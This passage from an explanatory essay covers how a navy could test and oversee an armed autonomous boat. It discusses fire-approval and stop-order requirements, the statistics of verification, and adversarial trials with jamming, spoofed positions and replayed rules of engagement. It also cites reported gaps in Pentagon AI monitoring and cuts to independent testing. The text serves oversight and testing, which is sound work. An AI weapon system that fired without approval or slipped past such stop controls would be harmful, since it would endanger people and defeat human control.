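Testers need to evaluate the boat and its officers together, because the combination can fail even if each passes alone. They should set the pass marks before the trials begin. For the strait, a navy might require that the gun never fires at another boat without approval, that a stop order makes the gun safe within one second, and that officers faced with an unlawful target reject it in time.

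Stop orders can be tested much more thoroughly than the officers who would have to give them. Engineers can run the orders automatically, and 3,000 successes in a row would show with about 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fails. Officers cannot take part in that many realistic encounters. If the navy ran 60 unannounced trials and the officers intervened in time in all of them, their failure rate could still be as high as 5% at the same confidence level. The design should therefore not depend on a last-second intervention to save someone's life.

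The trials should take place at the end of long, dull shifts, with as many boats per officer as the navy plans to use. A team playing the opponent should be free to jam the radio, falsify the boat's position, resend old ROE and approach with several boats at once. Testers should also change the rules halfway through an encounter and ask the officer afterwards which version the boat was following. After any significant software change, they would have to repeat the trials it could affect.

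Somebody also has to keep monitoring the boat after it enters service, and American practice is uneven. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

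Independent testers are also scarce. In 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, although staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive opponents. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.
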